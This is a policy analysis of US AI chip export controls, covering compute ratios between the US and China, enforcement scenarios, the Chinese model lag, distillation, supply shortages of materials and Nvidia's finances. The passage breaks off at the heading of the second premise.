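Rehman, who has no legal training, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill is too weak and too slow. The bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones, so an owner could prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports this, since prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers to hide where the real ones had gone (Jacobs, *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*). A location check would be much harder to fool this way, because a dummy server cannot sign a message with a chip's key.

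Rehman also notes that an earlier draft gave the department 180 days instead of a year. Stronger mechanisms would come only after a study of up to two years, and the department could then take two more years to require them. If Congress passed the bill this month, chips might not need these mechanisms until December 2030.

Industry leaders doubt that tracking will stop the trade, because high profits encourage smugglers to adapt. That is a reasonable objection to relying on tracking alone, but defeating a check on every chip costs a smuggler more than forging a customer's papers. A more serious limitation is that the requirement applies when exporters ship chips or owners transfer them abroad, so it would not affect the hundreds of thousands already in China. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor would also pass every location check, because it is where its papers say it is.

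### Why the ratios differ

Published comparisons put the United States anywhere from 6 to more than 100 times ahead of China, mostly because they compare different things:

| What is compared | US lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed in the US and all compute available to Chinese firms, including rented | about 6 to 1 | Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* |
| AI compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 | about 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
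| The largest AI data centre in the US and one of China's largest | about 14 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Compute for training models | about 16 to 1 | Institute for Progress, in ServerNews |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | about 26 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| US and Huawei output in 2026 | 43 to 111 to 1 | Institute for Progress, in Feith |

The 16 to 1 ratio cannot cover all the chips in both countries, because if China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, the US would need about 74 million. The world's leading designers had sold about 20 million by the time of ChinaTalk's April count, and Nvidia's 2026 output would add 23 million. The ratio makes sense only for training, since much of China's stock is H20s and Huawei chips that are better suited to answering requests.

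The 6 to 1 ratio is consistent with the total of 43 million chips. If 72 percent of them are in the United States, the share Epoch AI gives for the years since 2022, the country has about 31 million, or 6.7 times the Institute for Progress's figure for China. The 6 to 1 ratio is better for comparing how many users each country can serve, while the 16 to 1 ratio is better for comparing how large a model each can train. The production ratios show how the gap would grow if China had only the chips it makes itself.

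### Two scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group, a research firm, published two scenarios on 2 December 2026 for the gap between chips installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms. In one, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, the administration and Congress strictly enforce the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, depending on whether China succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

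| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement would widen the gap from 6 to 12 in 2027, because Chinese factories could not replace the rented and smuggled chips that quickly. By 2030 the result depends much more on those factories. Assuming the United States has the same number of chips with or without strict enforcement, the policy would leave Chinese firms with less than a third of the compute they would otherwise have if Chinese factories do badly, and three-fifths if they do well. The controls on chip-making machines and HBM therefore largely determine how much the controls on finished chips can achieve.

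Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that the gap under strict enforcement would probably be larger than 5. To hold the gap at 5, China would have to add one H100-equivalent for every five added in the United States. In Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2028, Huawei makes about one for every hundred that Nvidia makes. In its optimistic case for 2030, the ratio is roughly one for every seven, assuming Nvidia stops growing after 2028. Other Chinese designers would add to Huawei's total, so a gap of 5 is possible, but only if Chinese memory makers exceed their already ambitious plans.

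In the transactional scenario, if Chinese companies rented chips inside the United States, those chips would count both as American and as available to China. A gap of 3 to 1 could then understate the US advantage, because Washington could cut off China's access to the rented chips.

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House would prevent a firm choice. It says either policy can work only if Washington first stops smuggling and unregulated renting. Selling H200s would give the administration little leverage over Chinese customers if they could already get Blackwells, which are better, from smugglers.

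## AI development in China under the controls

The Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much training compute as the Chinese ones. The best Chinese models are still only about half a year behind. Poorer access to chips has therefore set Chinese developers back much less than one would expect from the compute gap alone, partly because they have found ways around the shortage.

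### Measuring the gap in months

Researchers usually estimate how far Chinese models lag by finding when an American model first matched the best Chinese model's test score. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, puts the current lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

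The estimated lag depends on how researchers date the models. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 scored 145.3 on the index, just below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so the lag was seven months from the announcement but just over three from the release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the usual estimates, because American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

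Chinese models' lag behind American ones has fluctuated but not disappeared. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best Chinese model by more than 300 points on Arena, a ranking of chatbots, according to Fortune (2026). By March 2026 the American lead was 2.7 percent, and Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reports. The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller change, estimating that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

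Small percentage gaps can mislead, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of only 3 percent between DeepSeek and its US rivals in October 2026, but Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* shows that this came from a single benchmark, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Chinese models tend to do worse on private tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be eight months behind, although DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to current American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the agency may have a political agenda, but private tests have the advantage that developers cannot train a model for the questions in advance.

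The gap between the best Chinese and American models seems to have widened since the summer. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July, ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warns that the lag could reach nine months. But the scores overstate the change, because Artificial Analysis added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

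### How much of the gap comes from the controls

The Institute for Progress estimates the gap from chips instead of test scores. Based on how AI capabilities have risen with compute in the past, it calculates that a 16-fold compute advantage should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead, or a little over three months per doubling. It then estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half months by training on the output of American models, the same gain they would get from four times as many chips. The remaining gap is close to the one researchers observe. This agreement supports the method only moderately, because there is little evidence on how much such copying helps.

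The controls are only one cause of the compute shortage. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and notes that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones. On the institute's scale, the higher price would set a company with a fixed budget back about two months, and the smaller budget would set it back six and a half. This rough calculation probably understates the effect of the controls, because some Chinese companies would have spent more if they could have bought the chips they wanted. But it suggests that Chinese developers would be short of compute even without the controls, because they have less money. 80,000 Hours says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

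RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect the whole AI ecosystem more than individual training runs, because a company can still gather enough chips for one good run. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes the effect on researchers, who have less freedom to try new ideas at Chinese laboratories and earn roughly an eighth of American salaries. Comparisons of the best models miss part of this effect because they leave out experiments that laboratories could not run.

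### More efficient and more open models

Chinese developers have become very good at getting results from limited compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, yet R1 scored much higher on Epoch's index. Part of the saving comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters (the numbers it learns in training) for each piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests. It still has to hold all its parameters in memory, which suited chips such as the H20. DeepSeek also invented a way to save memory by compressing the data a model stores about text it has already processed.

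These methods did not give China a lasting advantage. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that matched R1's score after training with a similar amount of computing. American developers can adopt published Chinese techniques and use them on many more chips. A Brookings article, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to be efficient. ChinaTalk questioned this because laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments, which gives them at least as good a chance of finding better methods.

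Most leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. This helps companies that are short of chips, because their customers can supply the computing. In August 2026, seven of the ten models most used by developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The strategy earns little money, however. Closed models took 96 percent of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Most people who download the largest open models also cannot afford to run them. Running Kimi K3 with the open-source program vLLM takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and a configuration listed by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, uses 64 or more chips.

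### Training abroad and the use of Huawei chips

Many developers have kept using American chips by training in other countries. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, 80,000 Hours reports. They had rented about 300 servers there and carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet could have taken months. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, according to ChinaTalk. Since Chinese companies cannot buy Blackwells legally, the laboratories must have rented them or obtained smuggled ones.

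Huawei's chips have so far been more useful for running models than for training them. When running a model, slower or less reliable chips mainly raise the cost of answering users' requests, but in training, one faulty chip can delay the whole run. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a Chinese analyst who says that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already handle much of the work of running models. An open-source project lists several Huawei systems that can run DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

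DeepSeek is also moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to CANN, Huawei's equivalent. DeepSeek and Z.ai are working with Huawei on systems that could also train models. But Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough computing for training, the consultant Paul Triolo told Voice of America, as Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in the same report that the real test would be how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform.

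### Distillation

Distillation means using the output of one AI model as training data for another. Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate that a developer simply prompts the first model to produce the data. American companies now use more than half of their computing to let models learn by trial and error, which is slow. Distillation is cheap because a developer that copies a stronger model's results can skip many of the failed attempts, which the stronger model's developer has already paid for. In an experiment described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

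Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models. CNAS (2026) uses "adversarial distillation" only for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, for example with false identities, on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September it reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, 151 million of them from Alibaba.

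On 8 September the NSA (2026), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" since at least late 2024. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the advisory said the companies were acting "likely with Chinese government awareness" and had bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among their developers.

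China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said that calling it an attack was a double standard. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and called the practice widespread in both countries. The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the charge of unauthorised access. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's improvements came from design changes.

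Distillation probably explains much of why the gap is so small, though estimates vary. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the lag would almost double without it, which is close to the Institute for Progress's estimate. Chan argued in testimony to Congress that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. He reportedly argued that copying could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake the Americans.

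Distillation is partly a consequence of the controls. A former ByteDance researcher said in *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, that shortages of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. The controls may therefore have slowed independent Chinese research more than the gap between finished models suggests, and made Chinese companies more dependent on American progress. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Developers can still copy the code and the sequence of actions a model produces, even when its reasoning is hidden.

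### Delays after the November 2026 rule

Z.ai had been expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. Reuters, cited by Lin, reported on 26 November that the new American rule on rented computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all access to computing abroad.

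These reports are weak evidence of the rule's effect so far. It took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished, and existing data centres can keep serving Chinese customers until February. Defences against distillation, which affect the later stages of training, may also have hindered Z.ai. Chan expects those defences to slow updates to existing models first, and the limits on renting to mainly affect the large training runs behind new ones. The rule is therefore more likely to delay GLM-5.5's successors than GLM-5.5 itself.

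Some companies have more to lose than others. Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Chan expects companies that have already adapted their software to Chinese chips to have a head start. Companies that order their own chips face a separate problem because of the stricter rules for foundries. According to ChinaTalk, the Financial Times reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

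ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later Chinese companies will reach a given amount of compute. It estimates a delay of a little over a month for each tenth of rented compute that the rule stops. At that rate, the delay by the end of 2028 would be somewhat more than ten months if the rule stopped all rented compute, and between five and six months if it stopped half.

The share of rented compute that the rule stops depends on how much the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves and how much compute reaches Chinese companies illegally. Suppose the rule covers 95 percent of rented compute, BIS approves a fifth of that, and 30 percent of the rest leaks. The rule would then stop about 53 percent (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7) and delay China by nearly six months. If BIS instead approved half, and half of the rest leaked, the delay would be under three months. ChinaTalk attributes about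 half of the spread in its results to uncertainty about the share stopped. It also stresses that the figures describe compute, and that the effect on models would probably be smaller because Chinese developers can still learn from American ones.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese innovation?

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares how often Chinese and American developers made their own copies of language-model projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software, around major US policy events. Weekly copies rose by 143 per thousand projects associated with China and by 12 per thousand associated with the United States. The difference was greatest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that use less computing power,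 such as compressing models.

The comparison with American developers removes the effect of events that influenced both countries equally, but not of events that affected China more. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, when Chinese developers had more catching up to do, and DeepSeek released V3 within a month of the December 2024 controls. Copying a project also takes almost no effort, so a rise in copies shows interest in open models rather than invention. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association and do not claim to have proved that the controls caused the change.

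The rest of the evidence is weaker. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a CSIS analysis of thirty firms that found no negative effect on innovation. This counts against the claim that the controls harmed innovation, but it cannot show that they sped it up in China. None of these studies compares Chinese AI development with a credible estimate of what would have happened without the controls.

The history of Chinese policy makes a large effect less likely. Jin and colleagues note that China's five-year plans for 2016 to 2020 and 2021 to 2025, which both predate the first major American controls on AI chips, made technological self-reliance a national priority. The second plan also promoted open-source software. China would therefore have subsidised Huawei and SMIC even without the controls. The government has also pushed companies towards Chinese chips by refusing most of the H200s that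 Washington approved.

The controls probably had more effect on private companies, which had little reason to give up Nvidia's better chips and software while they could buy them. DeepSeek's move to Huawei's software would have been harder to justify if the company had been sure of getting Nvidia chips in future. The Chinese analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the switch to domestic chips for running models. But the effect was limited. Companies rented and smuggled American chips when they could not buy them, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027.

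The controls therefore plausibly led Chinese companies to use domestic chips sooner while slowing their AI development. Chan expects the November rule to have both effects, widening the gap with American models in the near term and making Chinese companies less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. How soon the reduced vulnerability could offset the wider gap depends on whether Chinese chips can train leading models, which no Chinese developer has yet clearly shown.

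## AI development in the United States under the controls

American AI developers have not had a chip shortage like China's. Nvidia's quarterly revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, to $115.8 billion. On the American side, the controls have mainly hurt suppliers of parts and coatings, carmakers, and chipmakers' sales in China.

### Materials and the supply of chips

Some of the best evidence of harm to the supply of chip-making equipment comes from South Korea, where ETNews reported on 1 December 2026 that makers of laser tools could not get enough lenses made with germanium. The lenses go into carbon dioxide lasers, which cut wafers, drill holes in the boards that chips sit on and help generate the light in EUV machines. Most of the lenses come from Japan, where suppliers had about a year's stock of germanium in early 2026 and have since nearly run out. The wait for a lens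 has grown from a year at most to three to four years.

This shortage, like Japan's yttrium shortage, comes mainly from China's separate dispute with Japan, not from American chip rules. The delays could still spread to American chip factories, which use the same kinds of tools.

Yttrium is also scarce. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese company that makes protective coating materials for chip equipment, said in August that it had none to spare for export to China, according to 王 (2026), in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*. China sent the United States about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide in March 2026, nothing in May or June, and some again in July. Some Chinese suppliers withhold shipments even when they have a licence, because they fear that the buyer will pass the material to a restricted user. But the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said its production had not suffered.

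There is little sign that this has delayed AI chips or data centres. In November 2025 Nvidia's managers named power, financing, memory and foundry capacity as the constraints on growth, according to VectorShift, which summarises company earnings calls. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 75 percent in the quarter to July 2026, up from 72.4 percent a year earlier. Higher material prices have therefore not noticeably raised its costs, which makes sense because a chip needs so little of these materials.

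Other industries have suffered more. Jacobs reports in *US accelerates push to rebuild critical minerals supply chain* that China's 2025 restrictions temporarily stopped production at Ford's assembly plant in Louisville. According to 王, Reuters reported in May 2026 that a large American company with military and civilian business was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it could not get Chinese rare earth licences.

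No good measure exists of what the shortages cost chipmakers. Reuters based its February 2026 account of the shortages on interviews with two officials and 14 company executives, traders and analysts. Such interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. A chipmaker may also be paying more or using up its stocks even if its output has not fallen.

### Stockpiles, price guarantees and new mines

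The American government has responded to China's controls by spending more on minerals than it had in decades. According to VOA's *US races to build rare earth supply chain as China tightens controls* (2026), in February 2026 it began a reserve, modelled on the national oil stockpile, to hold 60 days' emergency supply of minerals such as gallium and cobalt. Dagens' *Trump's bold supply-chain gamble is heading for a brutal reality check* puts the size of this programme, Project Vault, at $12 billion. VOA also cites CSIS data showing that other government funding for rare earth and magnet projects, excluding shareholdings, totalled $7.6 billion between 2025 and June 2026, more than four times the total for 2020 to 2024.

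Some of the support protects new producers against Chinese price cuts. In July 2025 the Pentagon paid $400 million for 15 percent of MP Materials, an American rare earth company. It also promised to buy the entire output of the company's second magnet plant for ten years, and set a minimum price for the company's neodymium and praseodymium. These two metals make up much of a magnet, but neither is on China's 2025 lists of controlled rare earths. The price guarantee does not cover yttrium, the rare earth that matters most to chip factories.

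The Pentagon and private investors have each put $400 million into Atlantic Alumina, which plans to recover up to 50 tonnes of gallium a year at a single plant in Louisiana, according to the Townhall opinion column *Will Midterms Derail Trump-Led Reindustrialization?* (2026). That would be more than two and a half times American consumption in 2025.

Washington has also sought deals with allies, including a $20 billion minerals initiative with Australia, India and Japan. Cooperation with Europe has gone less well. According to a Financial Times column published in Arabic by Al Bayan in August 2026, European governments distrusted an American proposal on mineral prices at the G7, partly because of Trump's attempt to take Greenland. The column also argues that the US government has scattered money among companies with little mining experience, some of them with financial ties to people in the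 administration.

*Trump Says US Rare Earths Production Will Match China's Within 10 Months* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters in Manila on 17 November 2026, "We're gonna catch them within 10 months, they say". He also said the United States would have everything it needed by then, which is a smaller claim than matching China's production. His trade adviser, Peter Navarro, had said in September that the country could supply its own magnets within six to 18 months.

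Independent forecasts are much longer. VOA reports that analysts generally expect a supply chain largely independent of China to take five to ten years. Jack Lifton of the Critical Minerals Institute, a Canadian think tank, doubts that the United States could match China's capabilities even in a decade, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Says US Will Catch China On Rare Earth Mineral Production* (2026). Japan, which began reducing its dependence on Chinese rare earths after the 2010 dispute, has taken about 15 years to cut China's share of its supply from 92 percent to just under 60 percent.

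The magnet figures are also evidence against Trump's and Navarro's claims. The United States used about 48,000 tonnes of the most common rare earth magnets in 2025 and made about 300, according to the consultancy Arthur D. Little, cited by Dagens. Companies expect to have capacity for 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2026, so they would have to increase it almost tenfold in the following nine months to meet Trump's date. Another estimate puts American consumption at 35,000 tonnes, which would still require a sevenfold increase.

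Chip factories need far smaller quantities than carmakers, so they could become less dependent on China sooner. Even so, most of the planned yttrium supply will arrive after September 2027. The Japanese trading house Sojitz expects more from Malaysia in late 2027 at the earliest, and the French company Solvay expects its first shipments of material containing yttrium from Brazil in 2028.

### Lost sales and research

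Nvidia lost $2.5 billion in sales to the H20 restrictions in the quarter to April 2025 and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next quarter, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat*. Together these losses were about 12 percent of its revenue for the two quarters. AMD told investors in May 2025 that the restrictions would cost it about $1.5 billion that year, about 6 percent of its 2024 revenue.

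Nvidia's sales to direct customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong fell from about $9.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $4 billion in the next quarter. They totalled $19.7 billion in the full year to January 2026, or 9 percent of revenue, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). They had recovered to $7.9 billion by the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia says that licensed data-centre chips for China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue (less than $0.9 billion). The company warns that a product's final buyer and destination may differ from the direct customer's headquarters, so the other $7 billion is hard to interpret and the total is a poor measure of sales inside China.

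Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in November 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion a year to the company. That would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue at its latest rate of sales. Huang was arguing for looser controls at the time, and his estimate depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy freely, which it has not done even when Washington has approved the sales. The sales that went ahead were less profitable than usual because Nvidia has been unable to pass any of the 25 percent tariff on to its Chinese customers.

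The losses have not reduced Nvidia's research spending. The table combines figures from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements* with Nvidia's report for the first half of its 2027 financial year:

| Period | Revenue | Research and development | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $8.7 billion | 14% |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $12.9 billion | 10% |
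| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $18.5 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | $13.4 billion | 8% |

Nvidia's research spending fell as a share of revenue only because revenue grew faster. In the quarter to July 2026 the company spent $7.1 billion on research, 64 percent more than a year earlier, and $19.7 billion on buying back its own shares, so it could have paid for more research. The controls also took up the time of engineers who designed chips such as the H20 to fit American limits, but there is no public estimate of how much.

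The rule on rented computing could cost Nvidia more than the H20 restrictions did. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, expects no effect on total revenue because demand exceeds supply. United Daily News reports that Nvidia took the rule into account and still raised its growth forecast for the year from 70 percent to 75 percent. That forecast implies revenue of about $717 billion if the current quarter only matches the last one, and the Jefferies range would be 6 to 9 percent of that.

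### Where the chips went instead

Some of the chips kept from China went unsold. Huang said in 2025 that nobody else wanted the H20, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025), so Nvidia wrote off much of its H20 inventory. In the first half of its 2027 financial year, the company took a further $0.4 billion charge on unsold H200s and the parts it had ordered for them.

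The production capacity used to make chips for China is more useful to American developers than the chips themselves. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mostly because of long-term contracts for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Memory is so scarce that each chip made for China may mean one fewer for other customers.

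An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a B300 carries 288. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would therefore contain as much memory as about 294,000 B300s, or 5 percent of the chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. The number of B300s lost to these sales is probably smaller, because the two chips use different versions of the memory and a supplier cannot simply swap one for the other. This rough calculation suggests that sales on the scale of the H200 licences would slow American developers only slightly.

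Limits on cloud rentals make computing power available to other customers more directly, because the chips are already built. Kress said in December that cloud companies that had planned to serve Chinese customers were largely finding other buyers, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*. She did not say how many of these buyers were American. Measuring the full transfer of compute would require knowing what Nvidia and its customers would have done without the controls.

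### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia got removed from the 2025 defence package, would have addressed this concern by giving American buyers legal priority over Chinese ones. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill, Eastland reports. Huang said he did not know the bill's details.

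The proposal to give American buyers a right to buy finished chips before they go to China has a sound premise, since demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, but it would often achieve little. American buyers did not want the H20, so Nvidia could have offered it to them and then shipped it to China as before. Most would also prefer a Blackwell or Rubin chip to an H200. Their supply depends on how Nvidia allocates its memory and factory capacity before the chips are made.

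The January 2026 licensing rule addresses that choice better through its condition on foundry capacity, though BIS has little independent information for checking exporters' certifications. Banks's later bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would also cover high-bandwidth memory.

### American chips and Chinese models abroad

The controls also affect how far American technology spreads abroad. The November 2026 licence requirement for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries could push local data centre operators towards Huawei. A large shift is unlikely soon, because China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies. No figures on lost or delayed orders exist yet because the requirement is so new. Kress said Nvidia's sales to smaller cloud companies abroad are a small part of its business.

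American chips abroad can also run Chinese models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) found that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offered DeepSeek's latest model. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a data centre in Brazil can run one for Brazilian customers without renting computing power to a Chinese company. The November rule therefore does not restrict this. The paper argues that Washington's success in selling chips undermines its aim of getting the world to use American models, because the data centres that use those chips also help Chinese models to spread and earn money.

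In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "America wins when models like DeepSeek and Qwen run best on American infrastructure". Nvidia sells the same chips whichever model runs on them, and it warns investors that it could lose sales if developers moved popular open models to a competitor's hardware. American model developers have more to lose from Chinese models, since a customer who uses a cheap Chinese model may not pay for theirs.

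The size of that loss is unknown. OpenRouter's figures cover a single marketplace and miss companies that run Chinese models on their own or rented servers. Nobody publishes the share of American chips abroad that serve Chinese models. It is also unclear how many of those users would otherwise have paid for an American model, since some choose open models for their low price or to keep data on their own machines.

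## The argument for tighter controls, premise by premise

American companies have borne the cost of the controls fairly easily so far. This weakens one argument against tighter controls but does not show that they are worthwhile. The best argument for them has four premises:

1. Compute largely decides which country leads in AI.
2. American controls take away more computing power than China can replace.
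3. A lead of months matters, because AI that helps to build its successors could make the lead last, or because a lead gives the United States room to slow down safely.
4. Chinese retaliation and a faster Chinese move to self-reliance cost less than the controls gain.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the fullest published version of the argument. Anthropic wants the government to act against smuggling, rented chips, sales of chip-making machines and distillation, and argues that this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it competes with cheap Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, makes the best-known case against tighter controls, and he has at least as much to gain from selling chips.

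### Premise 1: compute decides who leads

Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant "controllable factor" that could let China catch up. China also has talented researchers, cheap electricity and plenty of data, but American rules can do little about those.

Huang disputed the premise in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They discussed Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected partners, who could then repair their software. Huang said Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing, which China already had in abundance. He argued that China can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them, because it has electricity to spare, and that most progress in AI has come from better algorithms.

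Huang described a threshold that China had already passed. Patel replied that there was no threshold, because any extra compute helps a developer train a better model or run more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* adds that finding better algorithms also takes compute. Patel's argument is stronger. American laboratories have far more chips than Huang's threshold would require, and they keep buying as many as they can. Spare electricity is useful only if a country has enough chips to use it, and Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

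The Institute for Progress's scale treats each doubling of compute as worth a little over three months. On that scale, if Chinese laboratories received as much compute as American ones tomorrow and nothing else changed, the American lead would disappear, probably within a generation or two of models. Anyone who expects the lead to survive must think that talent, data or money explains most of it.

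China would probably catch up with the United States but not overtake it. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. They learn from American models, wait for new training data to become cheaper and pick up techniques that others have already tested. Only a laboratory that is behind can benefit in these ways. Anthropic considers even a tie dangerous, because companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models with less testing.

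"Leading" can also mean using AI more widely. Anthropic accepts that China could gain an advantage with slightly weaker models if it deployed them faster. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst quoted by Tao, expects the gap between the best models to persist but thinks China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI affordable. Wide use also requires many chips, so compute matters under both meanings.

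### Premise 2: China cannot replace what it loses

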